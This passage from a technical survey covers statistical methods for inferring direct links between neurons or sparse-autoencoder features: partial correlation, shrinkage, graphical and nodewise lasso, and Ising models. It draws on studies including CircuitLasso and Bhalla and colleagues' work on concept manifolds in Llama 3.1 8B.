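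Partial correlation can also be nonzero when two units are conditionally independent. Suppose unit 3 is normal with variance 1, and units 1 and 2 each equal the square of unit 3 plus independent noise of variance 1. Units 1 and 2 are conditionally independent given unit 3, but their partial correlation is 0.67. Unit 3 is uncorrelated with its square, so linear regression on unit 3 removes none of the variation that units 1 and 2 share.

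### Why inversion fails

In practice the analyst has only the sample covariance matrix, C. With n rows of data, C has at most n − 1 nonzero eigenvalues (the variances along its principal axes), so it has no inverse when the units outnumber the rows. The other units then usually predict each unit exactly, as with on/off TopK codes. For 32,768 SAE features measured over 8,551 sentences, C has at least 24,218 zero eigenvalues.

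With slightly more rows than units, the sample covariance matrix can usually be inverted, but the resulting partial correlations are unreliable. For jointly normal data, a partial correlation given k other units is as noisy as an ordinary correlation computed from k fewer rows. With 1,000 rows and 900 units, each estimate conditions on 898 other units, so it is as noisy as an ordinary correlation from 102 rows.

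Units that nearly duplicate each other make the inverse unstable, even when the data table has many rows. Inversion replaces each eigenvalue with its reciprocal, so the result is dominated by the directions in which the data vary least, and noise affects those directions most. Two units with a correlation of 0.99 have a precision matrix with about 50 on the diagonal. If sampling error lowers the estimated correlation to 0.985, the diagonal falls to about 34.

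### Covariance shrinkage

The simplest remedy is to blend C with a matrix that is easy to invert. If every unit has variance 1, the usual choice is the identity matrix I:

C(α) = (1 − α)C + αI, with α between 0 and 1

This multiplies every correlation by 1 − α and raises every eigenvalue to at least α, so the inverse always exists. With α = 0.1, the inverse's diagonal entry for each of the two near-duplicates is 4.9 or 4.7, depending on which estimate of their correlation is used, so the same sampling error now has little effect.

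A common way to set α is to minimise the expected squared distance between C(α) and the true correlation matrix. If the sample correlations are roughly unbiased, the solution is approximately

α = (sum of the sampling variances of the correlations) / (sum of their squares)

with both sums over all pairs. Noisy correlations therefore get more shrinkage and strong ones get less. The rule needs no search over penalties, but the sampling variances have to allow for dependence between neighbouring tokens, or α will be too small.

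Shrinkage weakens the control for confounders. In the false-link example, α = 0.1 lowers the three correlations to 0.504, 0.72 and 0.63, and the partial correlation of units 1 and 2 rises from zero to 0.09. Adding noise to unit 3 would have the same effect. Shrinkage also leaves nearly every entry of Ω nonzero, so the analyst still needs a cut-off to decide which pairs count as linked.

### The graphical lasso

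A different remedy is to assume that most pairs have no direct link and to search for a precision matrix with many zeros. Phi, Hippert-Ferrer and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Low-rank Factorizations of Conditional Correlation Matrices in Graph Learning*, set out the standard version, the *graphical lasso*. It chooses the positive definite matrix Ω (one whose eigenvalues are all positive) that minimises

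tr(CΩ) − log det Ω + λ Σ |Ωij|, summing over i ≠ j

Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and det is the determinant. The first two terms measure how badly a normal distribution with precision matrix Ω fits the data, and their sum is smallest when Ω = C⁻¹. The third term penalizes each link in proportion to its size. This absolute-value penalty sets weak entries to exactly zero, whereas a squared, or ridge, penalty only makes them smaller.

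Inverting the fitted Ω gives a fitted covariance for every pair, which differs from the observed covariance by at most the penalty λ. Once λ reaches the largest observed correlation, the graph has no links.

Linking every pair of units whose absolute correlation exceeds λ divides the units into sets connected by chains of links. The graphical lasso with the same λ produces exactly the same connected sets. Using it to find these sets therefore gains nothing over thresholding ordinary correlations, and it adds information only about the links inside each set. Because the sets are the same, one can save computation by thresholding first and then solving the graphical lasso separately for each set.

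Computation is a serious constraint. Phi and colleagues note that the number of possible links grows with the square of p, and that most algorithms repeatedly invert or decompose a p × p matrix, which takes computation that grows with the cube of p. A dictionary of 32,768 features has 537 million pairs, and each matrix takes 8.6 gigabytes in double precision. Phi and colleagues reduce the computation by restricting Ω itself to low rank. They call this a strong restriction and expect models with more parameters to do better when data are plentiful.

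### The nodewise lasso

The *nodewise lasso* divides the problem into p separate regressions. For each unit i, it predicts the unit's activations from those of all the others and chooses the coefficients βij that minimise

(1/2n) × (sum of squared errors over the n rows) + λ Σ |βij|, summing over j ≠ i

Without a penalty and with unlimited data, βij equals −Ωij/Ωii, so βij is zero exactly when Ωij is zero. Each pair has two coefficients, one from each unit's regression. For units 1 and 3 in the example, these are 0.80 and 0.59, and the partial correlation is the square root of their product, 0.69.

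With limited data, one of the two coefficients may be zero and the other not. Under the "and" rule, the analyst keeps a link only if both are nonzero, and under the "or" rule if at least one is. The "and" rule gives fewer false links but misses more real ones, so it is the safer default when each link will need a resource-intensive follow-up test. The "or" rule suits a first pass whose output goes through further checks.

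The regressions can run in parallel, and each can have its own penalty, which helps when units differ greatly in variance or firing rate. An analyst interested in only a few units can run the regressions for just those units. The section on false links discusses nodewise-lasso graphs that researchers have built of features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs.

*Local graph estimation with pathwise false discovery control* (2025) compares the graphical lasso and the nodewise lasso on an example graph. The graphical lasso found 12 true links and 699 false ones, while the nodewise lasso found 22 true links and 57 false ones. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the graphical lasso, because its single penalty had to be low enough to give one particular unit at least one neighbour. The paper also uses the example to introduce a third method, which found 21 true links and 3 false ones.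 Still, the example illustrates the drawback of using one penalty for every unit.

A common way to save time is to screen out unlikely predictors first, often by pairwise correlation. *MCIR* (2026), a method for explaining a model's predictions, also conditions on a selected neighbourhood of variables. The paper warns that omitting a relevant variable can raise or lower the measured dependence, and that screening by pairwise correlation can miss variables that matter only in combination. Such a screen would miss the hidden link in the earlier example.

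### Skewed activations

A few very large activations can dominate a covariance. If two jointly normal units each have standard deviation 2 and their correlation is 0.5, exponentiating both lowers their Pearson correlation to 0.12. Their Spearman correlation, which replaces each value with its rank, stays at 0.48 because exponentiating does not change the order of the values.

The rank-based version of either lasso exploits this. It assumes that each unit is an increasing function of a hidden normal variable, a model that statisticians call *nonparanormal*. The analyst computes the Spearman correlation ρ of every pair, converts it to the correlation of the hidden variables with

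r = 2 sin(πρ/6)

and uses the resulting matrix in place of C. The objectives stay the same. The converted matrix can have slightly negative eigenvalues, which a little shrinkage corrects. A zero in the estimated Ω then means conditional independence even though the recorded activations are not normal, provided that the model holds.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Flow Encoders*, measured how much accuracy the graphical lasso loses on non-normal data. They generated 2,048 samples of 64 variables with known links and scored each method by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen linked pair ranks above a randomly chosen unlinked one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The graphical lasso scored 0.94 on normal data, 0.88 on truncated data and 0.78 on nonparanormal data. They did not try the rank-based version. If their nonparanormal transformations were increasing,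 as the definition requires, the rank-based version would have produced the same estimate as on the original normal data and avoided the loss on nonparanormal data.

Wang and colleagues propose a neural network that needs no such distributional assumption. With a general-purpose architecture, it scored 0.79 on the nonparanormal data, hardly better than the graphical lasso, and 0.95 on the truncated data. An architecture that favours links between neighbouring variables scored 0.97 and 0.98, but the true graph was a chain in which only nearby variables were linked. It is unclear how much of that gain would remain for features with no natural order.

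Ranks suit neurons with continuous activations, even skewed ones, but not SAE features that rarely fire. A feature that fires on 0.2% of tokens is zero on the other 99.8%, so almost all of its ranks are tied and the conversion formula no longer applies.

### Groups that share one driver

Partial correlation has a weakness that no amount of data will cure. Suppose m units of variance 1 all have correlation r with one another, as they would if one driver affected them equally. With J the m × m matrix of ones, their covariance matrix is (1 − r)I + rJ, and multiplying out confirms that its inverse is

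Ω = [I − (r / (1 + (m − 1)r)) J] / (1 − r)

Putting the entries of Ω into the partial correlation formula gives, for every pair,

r / (1 + (m − 2)r)

For m = 20 units with a pairwise correlation of r = 0.5, the partial correlation between any two given the rest is 0.05. The strength of coordination hardly matters, since raising r to 0.9 increases the partial correlation only to 0.052, and no positive r can take it above 1/(m − 1), or 0.053. The partial correlation is this small because the shared driver can be estimated almost exactly from the other 18 units. Holding them fixed nearly fixes the driver, which leaves little correlation between the remaining two.

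A cut-off of 0.1 would discard all 190 pairs in this group but keep an isolated pair with a correlation of 0.11. With limited data, the nodewise lasso would probably keep a few of the group's pairs, and which ones it kept would vary from sample to sample. Discarding these pairs is correct for a method that looks for direct links, since the units have none, but it makes such a method poor at finding a large set of features that all respond to one concept. Ordinary correlation does not dilute such groups, and neither does sparse canonical correlation analysis, which combines units into weighted sums.

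The *sparse-plus-low-rank* model keeps the shared driver and the direct links apart. Suppose that a few unrecorded variables act on the recorded units, and that everything is jointly normal. The precision matrix of the recorded units alone is then

Ω = K − L

where K holds the direct links between recorded units and L is the contribution of the unrecorded variables. The rank of L is at most the number of those variables. The analyst estimates both matrices by minimising

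tr(C(K − L)) − log det(K − L) + λ [Σ |Kij| + γ tr(L)], summing over i ≠ j

subject to K − L being positive definite and L having no negative eigenvalues. The penalty on K favours few direct links, the penalty on L favours few hidden drivers, and γ sets the balance between them.

For the 20 units correlated at 0.5, Ω is 2I − 0.095J. The model can represent this as K = 2I, which has no direct links, and L = 0.095J, which has rank one and affects all 20 units equally. The large entries of L then identify the group, even though the partial correlations between its members are small.

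The separation works only if each hidden variable affects many units and the direct links are few and scattered. A hidden variable that affects only two or three units looks the same as direct links among them. With several hidden variables, L shows their combined effect but does not determine the effect of each one. The model is most useful when the analyst suspects a broad influence, such as topic or input complexity, but has no label for it.

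### Choosing a method and a penalty

| Method | When to choose it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Direct inversion | Rows greatly outnumber units, and no units are near-duplicates | Very noisy otherwise |
| Shrinkage | The analysis needs a value for every pair among up to a few thousand units | No exact zeros, and confounders leak through |
| Graphical lasso | The analysis needs one consistent model of all the links | Cost grows with the cube of the number of units |
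| Nodewise lasso | There are very many units, or only a few are of interest | Two answers for each pair |
| Rank-based lasso | Activations are skewed but continuous | Fails when most values are tied |
| Sparse plus low rank | Unrecorded drivers probably affect many units | Two penalties, and strong assumptions |

The usual procedure for penalised methods is to start with a λ large enough to give an empty graph, lower it in steps and choose among the resulting graphs. Cross-validation fits each graph on part of the data and computes tr(CΩ) − log det Ω with C taken from the held-out rows. The held-out part should consist of whole texts, because tokens from the same text resemble each other. Cross-validation tends to keep too many links because it selects for prediction, and a few weak false links do little harm to predictions.

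When the aim is to identify links, the extended Bayesian information criterion is often a better choice. For a graph with E links, it is

n [tr(CΩ) − log det Ω] + E log n + 4gE log p

and the analyst picks the graph with the lowest value. The last term allows for the number of possible links, and g is usually 0.5. Because n should count independent samples, using the raw number of tokens will let in too many links. Theory suggests penalties proportional to √(log p / n), but the constant depends on unknown features of the data.

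Analysts normally rescale units to variance 1 so that the same penalty suits all of them. This is risky for rare features, because an on/off feature that fires on 0.2% of tokens has a rescaled value of about 22 whenever it is on, and a few coincidences can then produce a link. Both lassos also shrink the nonzero estimates towards zero, so it helps to refit the selected links without a penalty before reporting their strengths.

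### The neural connectomics challenge

The best-known test of partial correlation against ground truth comes from the First Neural Connectomics Challenge, where entrants had to recover the connections between simulated neurons from recordings that imitated calcium imaging. In calcium imaging, a neuron brightens when it fires and then slowly fades. *Simple connectome inference from partial correlation statistics in calcium imaging* (Sutera, Joly and colleagues, 2014) describes the winning entry, which scored an AUROC of 0.94161.

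They tested it and a simpler version on four simulated networks. Each had 1,000 neurons, about 15,000 directed connections and 179,500 time points, so the covariance matrix was easy to invert. The simpler version first filtered the signals to isolate sharp rises in brightness and give less weight to moments when much of the network was active. It then computed partial correlations, using only the 800 largest principal components to invert the covariance matrix.

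The table gives averages over the four networks. AUPRC is the area under the precision–recall curve, which rewards placing true connections at the very top of the ranking. A random ranking would score about 0.015.

| Method | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation, unfiltered signals | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Pearson correlation, filtered signals | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| Partial correlation, filtered signals | 0.93 | 0.32 |
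| The same with 800 components | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Full winning method | 0.94 | 0.40 |

Conditioning on the other neurons raised AUROC by only about 0.04 over Pearson correlation but doubled AUPRC. AUPRC matters more here because only about 1.5% of possible connections exist and anyone using the ranking would look only at the top. Partial correlation without the filters did worse than Pearson correlation with them, so deciding what counts as activity deserves as much care as choosing the estimator. Dropping the weakest 200 components hardly changed AUROC but improved AUPRC further, which fits the earlier point about noise in the smallest eigenvalues.

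The runner-up also relied on inversion, but it started from Pearson correlations. Magrans de Abril and colleagues describe the entry as recovering direct connections W from observed associations A through W = A(I + A)⁻¹. If A is the correlation matrix with its diagonal set to zero, W equals the identity minus the precision matrix, so the off-diagonal entries of W are the partial correlations before rescaling.

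These results are good evidence that conditioning helps when direct connections are the target and the recording is nearly complete. The simulation was favourable because it recorded every neuron, all connections were excitatory, and there were about 180 time points for each neuron. Sutera and colleagues' full method averaged the results of many filter settings and took 30 hours on a desktop computer. They think it overfits the simulator, and they recommend their simpler method for new data.

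### Regression between layers of artificial networks

Researchers studying artificial networks were slow to adopt partial correlation. In *Functional Network*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2022) built graphs of the neurons in small image classifiers. They considered partial correlation but chose Pearson correlation because partial correlation is difficult to estimate for many neurons. Near-duplicate neurons may well have been an obstacle, but shrinkage would probably have been feasible. The networks in their first experiments had only 400 to 1,500 hidden neurons, about as many as the connectomics networks, and image datasets of the kind they used contain tens of thousands of examples.

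CircuitLasso, the method in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, adapts the nodewise lasso to language models. It collects the activations in a matrix X, with one row per unit here, and chooses a matrix of weights A that minimises

‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ Σ |Aij|

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. The weight Aij can be nonzero only if unit i comes before unit j in the network's order of computation. Each unit is thus a weighted sum of earlier units plus an error. This rule keeps later layers, and the colliders in them, out of the regression. It also gives every link a direction and makes the "and" and "or" rules unnecessary, since each pair enters only one regression. For SAE features, the method fits each pair of layers separately.

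When the units have no known order, an algorithm can try to learn one. *Glyph* (2026) does this for concepts in a model of clinical data. It fits a similar penalised equation, allows no cycles among the links, and includes age, sex, smoking, heavy drinking and body mass index as extra variables. It describes the graph as exploratory. The order in CircuitLasso has a firmer basis because it comes from the architecture.

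The main test of CircuitLasso used InterpBench, a set of small transformers with known circuits. The baselines were edge attribution patching (EAP) and a refinement of it, EAP-ig. Both use gradients to estimate how the output would change if an activation took the value it has on an altered prompt. CircuitLasso treated the same original and altered prompts as ordinary data. Over 17 tasks, it averaged 3.16 missing or extra links per circuit, compared with 3.61 for EAP and 2.98 for EAP-ig. It took 16.3 seconds per task, compared with 33.7 for EAP and 49.1 for EAP-ig.

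The paper concludes that CircuitLasso matches the accuracy of the best baseline in much less time. It is clearly faster, but the claim about accuracy needs some qualification. The true circuits in the 16 synthetic tasks average only 3.3 links, so a method that returned no links would average 3.3 errors. CircuitLasso averaged 2.3 and EAP-ig 2.2. CircuitLasso found 40% of the true links in an average circuit, against 49% for EAP-ig, and found none in four of the tasks. Its average precision was also lower, at 0.71 against 0.85, but that average counts a circuit with no links as zero. Pooling the links from all 16 tasks gives a precision of about 0.76 for each method, so the main difference is that CircuitLasso misses more true links.

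The second experiment traced links between SAE features across the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, using sentences that linguists had marked as grammatical or not. Some of the links make sense. A layer 12 feature for words ending in "-self" traces back through similar features to layer 8, and a layer 9 feature for hunger and thirst leads to a layer 10 feature for eating. But the method also linked hunger and thirst in layer 11 to the "-self" feature in layer 12. The paper attributes this link to the two concepts often occurring in the same sentence. Averaging each feature over a whole sentence, instead of using one row per token, makes such links more likely.

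The penalty for the final step, which predicts grammaticality from last-layer features, was chosen by comparing accuracy on test sentences. Without a penalty, accuracy was 99.4% on the training sentences and 71.1% on the test sentences, a clear sign of overfitting. With the chosen penalty, it was 95.7% on the training sentences and 72.8% on the test sentences. The heaviest penalty removed almost all the weight from the features, yet test accuracy was still 69.1%. The features therefore added less than four percentage points, which is weak evidence that they are the model's mechanism for judging grammar. The chosen solution was also not very sparse, since about 18% of the 32,768 coefficients, or roughly 5,800, were 0.01 or larger.

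In tests that disabled features inside GPT-2, the circuits did about as well as those from SHIFT, a method based on interventions. These tests used the same sentences that had produced the circuits. The paper also removed individual links, but only by setting coefficients to zero in the regression. This shows which links matter to the fitted model, but not whether GPT-2 uses them.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained classifiers to predict people's professions from biographies in which profession and gender were strongly correlated. They ranked SAE features by their regression coefficients, identified the gender-related ones by hand and set them to zero. With features from Gemma-2-9B, this procedure took 107 seconds and gave 81.5% accuracy on a balanced test set, while SHIFT took 908 seconds and gave 77.1%. After the classifiers were retrained, the accuracies were 96.9% and 96.0%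 respectively. This is a useful application of sparse regression, but it provides no evidence about links between features because it only uses features from a single layer to predict a label.

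## Modelling which features switch on together

CircuitLasso and the other methods in the previous section fit linear models to activation strengths, which suits SAE features poorly. The Ising model is the standard model for on/off data, and its main application to a language model so far is Bhalla and colleagues' study of continuous concepts.

### Why a normal distribution fits SAE features badly

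Suppose a feature fires on 0.2% of tokens, always with strength 1. Its mean activation is 0.002 and its standard deviation is 0.045. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation puts 48% of its probability below zero, although the feature's activation is never negative. It also assigns no probability to exactly zero, which is the feature's activation on 99.8% of tokens.

Bhalla and colleagues conclude that methods based on the normal distribution give inconsistent estimates of conditional independence for SAE features, meaning that more data would not remove the errors. This is right, although an analyst with enough data can estimate the partial correlations themselves accurately. The errors come from using partial correlations to judge conditional independence, as the earlier examples showed.

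The same thing happens with on/off features. Suppose features A and B are each on half the time, independently. Features 1 and 2 each fire with probability 1.2% when A and B are both off, 10% when only one is on, and 50% when both are on. Given A and B, features 1 and 2 fire independently, but their partial correlation is 0.05. This is because a straight line can't fit the rise from 1.2% to 10% to 50%, and it leaves the same error in both features' firing probabilities. With enough tokens, either lasso would report a link between features 1 and 2.

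The odds of firing, meaning the probability of firing divided by the probability of not firing, are 1 to 81, 1 to 9 and 1 to 1, so each driver multiplies them by nine. A model that adds effects on the logarithm of the odds therefore fits these features exactly, with no link between features 1 and 2.

### The Ising model

The Ising model works this way. Let s_i be +1 when feature i is on and −1 when it is off. The model gives each on/off pattern s the probability

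p(s) = (1/Z) exp(Σ h_i s_i + Σ J_ij s_i s_j), with the second sum over pairs i < j

The field h_i adjusts how often feature i fires, the coupling J_ij links features i and j, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see what a coupling means, compare two patterns that differ only in feature i. Every term without s_i cancels, which leaves

log odds that feature i is on = 2h_i + 2 Σ J_ij s_j, summing over j ≠ i

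Switching feature j on changes s_j from −1 to +1, which adds 4J_ij to the log odds that feature i fires. This multiplies the odds by exp(4J_ij), regardless of which other features are on. The factor is called the *conditional odds ratio* of the two features, and it is the same if i is switched on and j's odds are measured instead. A coupling of 0.25 gives a ratio of about 2.7, and a coupling of −0.25 gives about 0.37.

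For a rare feature, even a large odds ratio leaves the probability low. If feature i fires on 0.2% of tokens when feature j is off, a coupling of 0.25 raises this to 0.54% when j is on, and a coupling of 1 raises it to about 10%. These figures code off as −1. If off is coded as 0 instead, the odds ratio is exp(J), and a coupling of 0.25 gives a ratio of only 1.3, so couplings from two papers are comparable only if both use the same coding.

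Unlike correlation, the odds ratio has a scale that suits rare features. Suppose two features each fire on 0.2% of tokens and no other feature is involved. Their coupling is 0.17 if they fire together twice as often as chance predicts, and −0.17 if they do so half as often. Their correlations in these two cases are 0.002 and −0.001, which are too small for any practical threshold to detect.

The coupling between two variables can also have the opposite sign to their correlation. *Minimax entropy* (Carcamo, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three on/off variables, where J12 = 3, J23 = −2 and J13 = 1. Variables 1 and 3 have a positive coupling, but their correlation is −0.73. This is because variable 1 strongly tends to match variable 2, while variable 3 tends to oppose variable 2, and this indirect effect outweighs the direct coupling.

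Like partial correlations, the couplings between features that share a driver get weaker as the group gets larger. If two features are each on half the time and have a correlation of 0.5, their coupling is 0.55, an odds ratio of 9. In a group of 20 such features, with every pair correlated at 0.5, each coupling is about 0.07, an odds ratio of 1.3. A penalty that removes weak couplings could therefore remove many of the couplings in a large group.

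### Where the method comes from

Many distributions can have the same firing rates and pairwise correlations. Carcamo and colleagues explain that the Ising model has the highest entropy of these, so it adds no structure beyond what the rates and correlations require. Bhalla and colleagues trace its use for neural activity to a 2006 study by Schneidman and others.

The firing rates and pairwise correlations fix every field and coupling, leaving the model with no free parameters. Comparing its predictions about groups larger than pairs with the recordings is therefore a demanding test. Meshulam and Bialek (2024) review such tests in *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* and describe the predictions as extraordinarily successful in at least some cases.

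John Hopfield's older model of memory uses the same mathematics, but its J_ij is the physical strength of the connection between two neurons. The couplings here describe patterns of activity, not physical connections.

### Fitting one feature at a time

The direct way to fit the model is to choose the fields and couplings that make the recorded patterns most probable. This requires computing Z, a sum over all possible patterns, and 512 features have about 10^154 of them. *Pseudo-likelihood* avoids the sum by replacing the probability of a whole pattern with the probability of each feature's state given the states of all the others. Z cancels from these conditional probabilities, as it did above.

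The fitting then takes three steps.

1. *Regress each feature on the others.* The log-odds formula is a logistic regression, which predicts an on/off outcome from a weighted sum. With predictors coded −1 and +1, the coefficient for feature j in the regression for feature i is 2J_ij, so the analyst halves it. With predictors coded 0 and 1, it is 4J_ij.
2. *Choose a penalty.* Without one, two features that never fire together would get a coupling of minus infinity. Bhalla and colleagues follow IsingFit, a procedure from psychology that uses the lasso penalty and the extended Bayesian information criterion. For a regression with m nonzero coefficients, n rows and c features, the criterion becomes −2 × (log-likelihood) + m log n + 2g m log(c − 1), again with g = 0.5.
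3. *Make the couplings symmetric.* The regressions for features i and j each estimate J_ij, and the two estimates will differ somewhat. The simplest remedy is to average them. If one is zero and the other is not, the average is nonzero, so averaging acts like the "or" rule. Bhalla and colleagues instead impose symmetry during fitting, which gives a single estimate per pair.

When features are rare, the penalty makes negative links much harder to detect than positive ones. With a million tokens and 512 features, an extra coefficient must raise the log-likelihood by about 10 to lower the criterion. Two independent features that each fire on 0.2% of tokens should fire together about four times. If they never do, adding a negative coupling raises the log-likelihood by only about 4, so it is left out. When the features are slightly more common and the coupling is kept, the size of a strong negative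 coupling depends on the penalty as well as on the features.

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, adapted the method to attention heads, using a ridge penalty and averaging the two estimates. Xu counted a head as on when its largest attention weight was above its own median over 2,000 examples. Each head was therefore on in half of the examples, and two independent heads would be on together in about 500, so rarity is not a problem. In the language model OLMo 1B, five heads in the first layer had an average coupling of 0.34 with one another, an odds ratio of about 3.8. Their couplings with other heads had an average size of 0.06, which for a positive coupling is an odds ratio of about 1.3. Xu treats such a cluster only as a proposal, to be tested by disabling the heads.

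### When a zero coupling means independence

Appendix F of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* gives the theory behind the method. If every on/off pattern has positive probability and the Ising model is correct, the coupling J_ij is zero exactly when features i and j are conditionally independent given all the others. A zero coupling therefore means the same thing for on/off features as a zero entry in the precision matrix means for jointly normal variables. TopK codes violate the positive-probability assumption, as explained earlier.

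The other assumption is that features interact only in pairs, which positive probabilities do not guarantee. Suppose three features are each on half the time, and feature 3 is usually on when exactly one of features 1 and 2 is on, and usually off otherwise. Every pair is uncorrelated, so all three fitted couplings are zero. But once feature 3 is known, features 1 and 2 depend strongly on each other.

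The theorem also covers only the features in the model. Conditioning removes the effect of a common cause, such as topic, only as far as the recorded features track it. A coupling also doesn't show that two features represent the same concept, because features for different concepts will have a coupling if the concepts tend to appear together and no other feature explains why.

### What the signs of couplings mean

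The activations for a continuous concept such as temperature tend to lie on a curve or curved surface, which Bhalla and colleagues call a *manifold*. An SAE can represent a manifold in three ways, each with a different pattern of couplings.

| Arrangement | Features that fire at one point of the shape | Size of the group | Couplings in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | The same few features at every point | About the number of dimensions the shape spans | Mostly positive |
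| Shattering | One feature, or very few, for each region | Much larger | Mostly negative |
| Dilution | Several features with overlapping regions | Much larger | Mixed |

In capture, the strengths of the features encode the position on the shape. A circle spans two dimensions, so two features can be enough. Capture and shattering both produce strong couplings, so Bhalla and colleagues search for groups using the size of each coupling, regardless of its sign.

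They tell the three cases apart by the group's size and its *signed cohesion*, the average over all pairs, counting a positive coupling as +1 and a negative one as −1. Seven mutually exclusive features, one for each day of the week, have a signed cohesion of −1. If six features divide up a circle of hues, with positive couplings between neighbours and negative ones between the rest, six of the 15 pairs are positive and nine are negative. The signed cohesion is then −0.2, which suggests dilution.

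Signed cohesion ignores the size of couplings, so a coupling of 0.001 counts as much as a coupling of 1. After a penalised fit, many couplings are exactly zero, and a group made up mostly of zeros has a signed cohesion near zero, just as a group with mixed signs does. An analyst should therefore check that a group with apparently mixed couplings really contains strong ones of both signs. Absorption, described earlier, may also cause negative couplings.

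### A test with 48 known shapes

Bhalla and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data built from known shapes. They made 48 shapes (six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, disks and line segments), scaled them to the same typical size, and placed each at a random orientation in 128-dimensional space. Each input was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen shapes, plus negligible noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features on two million inputs, using nine values of k from 3 to 25.

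To find groups, they fitted the Ising model, clustered the features by the sizes of their couplings and checked that each group's activations varied mainly along a few directions. The couplings formed clean blocks that matched the true shapes when k was between about 8 and 16. With smaller k, the blocks were weak because features were shared between several shapes. The blocks broke into fragments when k was larger, because many redundant features covered each shape. Reconstructing the data from the recovered groups reproduced all eight types of shape.

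The SAEs came closest to capturing the shapes at around k = 4, below the range where the blocks were cleanest. The couplings can therefore reveal a shape even when no compact set of features represents it. This range of k probably does not apply to other SAEs. The four shapes in an input span 10.5 dimensions on average, so the best k may reflect how much each input contained.

This is good evidence that the method can work, but the test was easier than a language model in three ways:

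- *The concepts were almost unrelated.* Because the four shapes were chosen at random, the presence of one had a correlation of only −0.02 with the presence of another. The experiment could not show whether the couplings separate features of one concept from features of different concepts that often occur together.
- *There was enough room.* The 48 shapes together span at most 126 dimensions and had 128 available. Researchers generally believe that language models represent many more concepts than they have dimensions.
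- *The features fired often.* With k between 8 and 16, the average feature fires on 1.6% to 3.1% of inputs. Two independent features at those rates fire together about 240 to 980 times in a million inputs, compared with about four times for average features in the Llama SAE below.

### Groups in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues then applied the method to a BatchTopK SAE they had trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The SAE has 32,768 features, of which an average of 64 fire on each token. Without any labels, the search found separate groups for temperature, colours and political bias, all concepts they had already studied with labelled data. It also found a group they had not been looking for, which tracks epistemic uncertainty in scientific text, such as the degree of measurement error or imprecision.

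These examples are encouraging but do not give a success rate. The researchers had assembled labelled data for nine concepts, including age, years, days of the week and sentence length, and they name three as recovered. They had no labelled dataset to compare with the uncertainty group, and they reasonably present it as a demonstration that the method can generate hypotheses.

They also have evidence that Llama uses some of the curves. For five concepts (temperature, age, years, colours and days), they shifted the layer's activations along the curve, and the probabilities of related words such as "cold", "warm" and "hot" changed smoothly. These interventions used directions computed from the activations themselves, without the SAE groups, so they support the existence of the curves but do not test the groups. The five concepts also do not include political bias or epistemic uncertainty.

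Llama's SAEs also fall into dilution, the least favourable of the three arrangements. When Bhalla and colleagues reconstructed each shape from a growing number of features, accuracy kept improving well past the number of dimensions the shape spans, which is a sign of dilution. The couplings within groups were also a mix of positive and negative. According to their analysis, capture and shattering give clear clusters but dilution does not, so they need the additional check on each group's activations.

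The researchers call recovery after training "possible but unreliable" and describe the method as a workaround. Features that respond to several concepts make it harder to tell which features fire together, and the groups can only be as good as the SAE's division of the shape. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, has since proposed a different kind of dictionary, the block-sparse featurizer, partly to avoid this extra step.

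### Did conditioning on other features help?

In the comparison of similarity measures described earlier, conditional co-activation separated the nine features as well as the Ising model's couplings did. It needs only counts of how often each feature fires and how often each pair fires together. On this evidence, an analyst has little reason to run the thousands of regressions needed to fit an Ising model before trying the counts.

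The Ising model may have an advantage that didn't show up with nine hand-picked features, though. In a full dictionary, conditional co-activation would make a feature that fires almost everywhere seem to belong to every group. The Ising model can account for the frequent firing through the feature's field and leave its couplings at zero, but the upper limit on firing rate suggested earlier would have much the same effect.

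A fairer test of conditioning would compare the couplings with a pairwise measure that also adjusts for firing rates. The comparison included one such measure, *pointwise mutual information*, which is the logarithm of the ratio between how often two features fire together and how often they would by chance. For rare features, it nearly equals the log odds ratio with no other features held fixed. It separated the concepts less cleanly than the couplings did, which is weak evidence in favour of conditioning. But the penalty on the couplings could also explain the difference, since pointwise mutual information is known to be erratic when two features have fired together only a few times.

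### What a good fit proves

An Ising model can predict a network's on/off patterns well even if it has missed some links or if larger interactions matter. In a three-variable example from Carcamo and colleagues, a model that matches only the correlations for pairs 1–2 and 2–3 has no coupling between variables 1 and 3, whose true odds ratio is 55. Yet its entropy is 1.640 bits, compared with 1.637 for the true distribution. The missing link hardly affects the fit because the patterns that would reveal it almost never occur.

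Neuroscientists are having a similar argument about brain recordings. One side holds that direct dependencies explain most neural activity. In a direct model, each input neuron has its own effect on the log odds that an output neuron fires, and inputs do not interact:

P(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − Σ w_i x_i))

Here y is the output, the x_i are inputs coded 0 or 1, and b and the w_i are fitted numbers. This is the same logistic regression that pseudo-likelihood uses for each feature, so the argument applies to Ising models of SAE features too.

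The case for direct dependencies rests on how well direct models predict neural activity. In recordings from CA1, a region of the hippocampus, these models predicted how often a neuron fired together with two or three particular inputs. According to *Feature leakage and the identifiability of direct-dependency entropy models of neural activity* (Safaai and Sabatini, 2026), the reported predictions were within experimental error in more than 99.8% of cases. Safaai and Sabatini accept that direct models predict well but dispute that this shows how the neurons work, because a direct model can absorb the effects of interactions it does not contain.

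In their main simulation, the output depended only on products of pairs of inputs. They measured the fraction of the inputs' information about the output that a direct model could capture. This fraction was zero for independent inputs and 0.84 for on/off inputs correlated at 0.9. It stayed near zero at every correlation for inputs drawn from a normal or uniform distribution, and was between 0.42 and 0.65 for skewed continuous inputs correlated at 0.9. A model that included the products still predicted new data better in every case, so the interactions remained detectable.

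The reason lies in the arithmetic of on/off variables. Let p_i be the probability that input i is on, and let d_i = x_i − p_i be its deviation from that average. An interaction between inputs i and j depends on the product d_i d_j. Because x_i can only be 0 or 1,

d_i² = (1 − 2p_i) d_i + p_i(1 − p_i)

Multiplying by d_j and averaging gives

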